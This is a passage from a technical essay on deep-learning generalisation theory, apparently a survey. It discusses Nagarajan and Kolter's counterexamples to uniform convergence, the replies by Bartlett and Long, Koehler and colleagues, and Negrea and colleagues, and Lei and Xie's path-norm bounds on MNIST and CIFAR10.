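This does not contradict the theorem for balls of fixed radius, because the classifier's displacement has length 6√n, which grows with n. Its margin on the training data is about 36 and its inputs have length about 5.7, so the main term of the norm bound is about 1.9 for every n. The bound holds, but it is useless because it exceeds 1. The same happens with random labels, although the labels here contain no noise.

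The task is artificial in that the signal gets weaker as n grows. If u is fixed instead, the signal's contribution to y·h(x) grows in proportion to n, while the stored noise still contributes −32 on the flipped examples. With the length of u kept at its value for n = 1,000, the two contributions cancel at n = 8,000. At n = 16,000, the classifier also gets the flipped examples right, so the counterexample no longer works.

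### Two spheres and 100,000 neurons

Nagarajan and Kolter's second example avoids this weakness because the distribution stays the same as n grows. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates. One class is spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons learns to tell them apart using ordinary SGD, with batches of 64 and a step size of 0.1. Training stops when the network classifies 99% of the examples with a margin of 10.

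The network generalises, and its test error falls roughly as 1/√n between about 4,000 and 65,000 training examples. To construct S′, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight in or out to the other sphere and changed its label to match. S′ again has the same distribution as S, but the network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 points. They measured the network's errors in an experiment instead of deriving them. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier.

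Pictures of the decision boundary show how both results are possible. Near a random new point, the boundary usually runs between the two spheres and separates them correctly. Near a training point, it bulges so far that both spheres lie on that point's side. A training point and its copy in S′ are only 0.1 apart, so the copy falls inside the bulge. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a new point almost never falls inside a bulge.

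Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD on deep networks generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training data. In the linearisation of a wide network, this would mean that part of the displacement determines the output on most inputs, while the rest fits accidental details of the training set and hardly affects the output on new inputs. A norm of the displacement includes both parts.

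On a pessimistic reading, the attempt to explain deep learning with norms has failed. The bounds can grow as training data are added, and a better norm would not fix them in the two-spheres example. A successful theory would have to stop considering the worst function in a class and treat the fluctuations around the training points separately from the simple boundary elsewhere. In the last part of his thesis, Nagarajan instead estimates generalisation from unlabelled data, without a complexity measure.

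That reading is too strong for two-layer networks. Stability proofs already cover some of them without uniform convergence, and Nagarajan and Kolter recommend stability as a direction for future work. They also say their results don't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Early stopping also limits the displacement. But the objection still applies to networks trained to a large margin with small batches and no regularisation, which is a common case.

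### Ignoring functions that do not fit the data

In reply, Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that in this kind of example a good classifier does badly on S′. To guarantee that a trained network is good, we only need to rule out a bad classifier that does well on the data. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they knew of no existing technique that gives one.

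*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear regression by requiring a guarantee only for functions with zero training error. Since h misclassifies S′, a guarantee on S′ no longer has to cover it.

Their data consist of Gaussian inputs x and labels y = w*·x + noise, with at least as many coordinates as examples. With high probability, every weight vector w that fits the training data exactly and has length at most B satisfies

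expected squared error ≤ B² · (average squared length of x)/n,

up to a factor that tends to 1 as n grows. B must be at least the length of w*.

This bound can be accurate even when B grows as √n. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, w* has length 1 and the average squared length of x is 1. If the inputs vary in many more than n directions, the shortest weight vector that fits 10,000 noisy labels has length at most about 1 + 0.5 · √10,000 = 51. The bound is then 51²/10,000 = 0.26, just above the noise variance of 0.25, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve. Researchers call this benign overfitting, because the model fits all the noise in the training labels and still predicts almost as well as possible.

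The constant in front of the bound has to be 1, because a factor of 2 would give 0.52, which wouldn't show that the predictor is nearly optimal. Earlier bounds for general data have the same form, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. The proof of the sharp version depends on Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the sharp bound shouldn't hold more widely, but they leave this open and treat only linear regression. They also accept that guarantees covering all predictors, whatever their training error, can't explain benign overfitting in settings like theirs.

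### Applying uniform convergence to a stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept even more of the criticism. They prove that in their own examples, no class that is likely to contain the learned predictor has a useful two-sided bound. Their solution is to apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, Q, that resembles the learned predictor h but depends less on the training data. On average, the gap of h is the sum of

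- the expected loss of h minus the expected loss of Q,
- the expected loss of Q minus its training loss, and
- the training loss of Q minus the training loss of h.

Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle term.

One of their examples imitates the flipped noise. The inputs are random strings of, say, 40 bits, and the label depends on which bit is in the majority. The learned rule is wrong only on inputs that are not in the training set but whose opposites, with every bit flipped, are. With 1,000 training examples, its error rate is about one in a billion. Flipping every bit and label in the training set gives a dataset with the same distribution, and the original rule almost certainly gets every example in it wrong. Two-sided uniform convergence therefore gives a bound of nearly 1.

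The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and averages over all possible values of those bits. With k = 20, its error on the dataset of opposites falls to about one in a million, because it no longer specifies exactly which inputs to get wrong. Its expected loss on new data is the same, on average, as that of the learned rule. The resulting bound on the gap is 0.007, which is far above one in a billion but not vacuous.

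In Negrea and colleagues' other example, linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the predictor that training would have returned without the label noise. Uniform convergence applies to this surrogate, but they need other methods to show that the noise does little harm to the real predictor. They describe uniform convergence as providing only part of the explanation. Finding a surrogate took detailed knowledge of each problem, and they do not construct one for a neural network.

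### When the predictor looks the same in both cases

Bartlett and Long's own theorem is stronger than the spheres example in one way, because it also covers one-sided bounds. It concerns the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data in linear regression. The theorem applies to any bound on the excess error (the expected error minus the lowest possible) that depends only on the learned predictor, n and δ, holds for a broad set of distributions, and does not get much worse when n increases by up to a factor of two. For each such bound, there are well-behaved distributions where the true excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most large n the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

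The proof uses two situations that lead to the same kinds of predictor. In the first, the inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat, so memorising their noise does little harm. In the second, they come from a finite list about as long as the training set, so new inputs often repeat old ones. For an input that appeared exactly once in training, the prediction is that input's one noisy label, and its expected squared error is twice the noise variance. If the list has exactly n entries, about 37% of them appear exactly once, so the excess error is at least 0.37 times the noise variance. A bound that depends only on the predictor has to be large in the second situation, so it is also large in the first, because the predictors are of the same kinds.

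Koehler and colleagues point out that this theorem need not apply to a bound that uses the training error. In the finite case, the same input can appear twice with different labels, and no predictor fits both. The theorem also depends on label noise. Bartlett and Long note that several guarantees for networks that fit their data exactly fail when the labels are noisy. One is Cao and Gu's, whose bound on the excess error then never falls below a constant.

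### Values below 1 on MNIST and CIFAR10

These arguments don't rule out useful bounds in favourable cases, and Lei and Xie report some. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on the MNIST task of telling 1 from 7, with 13,007 training images, and on telling aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR10, with 10,000. Widths again started at 64, but limited computing resources kept the CIFAR10 networks to at most 131,072 neurons. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 neurons and about 268 million hidden weights, or about 20,000 per training image.

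Lei and Xie trained both layers with SGD on the logistic loss, using batches of 256 and the small step size, momentum and early stopping described earlier. They allowed up to 50 passes over the data on CIFAR10, instead of 20, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then evaluated their path-norm bound, with all its constants, for the ramp loss with margin 1.

Lei and Xie's bound was below 1 at every width on both datasets. Every older bound in the comparison exceeded 1 in at least one setting. These older bounds included the VC bound, the path-norm bound measured from zero, and bounds from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, from both papers by Neyshabur and colleagues, and from Magen and Shamir. Magen and Shamir's bound requires a smooth activation, and Lei and Xie left out its smoothness constant, which favours the older bound. They did not evaluate Daniely and Granot's bound because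 its constants are hard to track.

This is progress on the first of Nagarajan and Kolter's requirements. The bound applies to the trained network itself, without added noise or compression, and its value changes little with width. But the conditions were favourable, because two classes of clean images are much easier to separate than ten, and guessing between two classes already achieves an error rate of 0.5.

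The short training also helps a lot to keep the bounds small, as SGD took at most about 2,000 steps even on CIFAR10. If the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m, the simple theorem for a fixed training time gives bounds of about 0.19 on MNIST and 0.42 on CIFAR10 at δ = 0.01, even with full allowance for momentum. These bounds hold at every width and need no path norm. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Lei and Xie's networks, which also train their output weights, but these bounds suggest that short training is much of the reason a gap bound can fall below 1.

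A bound below 1 can still be far from the true gap. Lei and Xie's formula uses the path norm plus 1, so it stays positive even for a network whose weights have not changed. With 13,007 examples and δ = 0.01, the formula gives at least about 0.13, even without the term for the output weights. The comparison covers only bounds, not measured gaps, so we can't tell from it how close any bound is to the true gap. A test set of 1,000 images would give the error rate to within about 0.05.

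A small gap also guarantees little if the training loss, which in this bound is the ramp loss, is high. If training stops when the outputs on correctly classified images are only about 0.5, the ramp loss on those images is also about 0.5. Adding a gap bound of 0.5 would then bound the test error by about 1, which guarantees nothing.

The experiments also don't address the 2019 objection about growth with n, because Lei and Xie varied the width but trained on the full dataset each time. To test whether the path norm grows with n, one could train on, say, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images with the same step size and batch size, stop at the same large margin each time, and compare the bound with the measured gap. If the path norm grew as n^0.4, as the distance did in the deep MNIST networks, the bound's main term would fall by only about 21% between 1,000 and 10,000 images.
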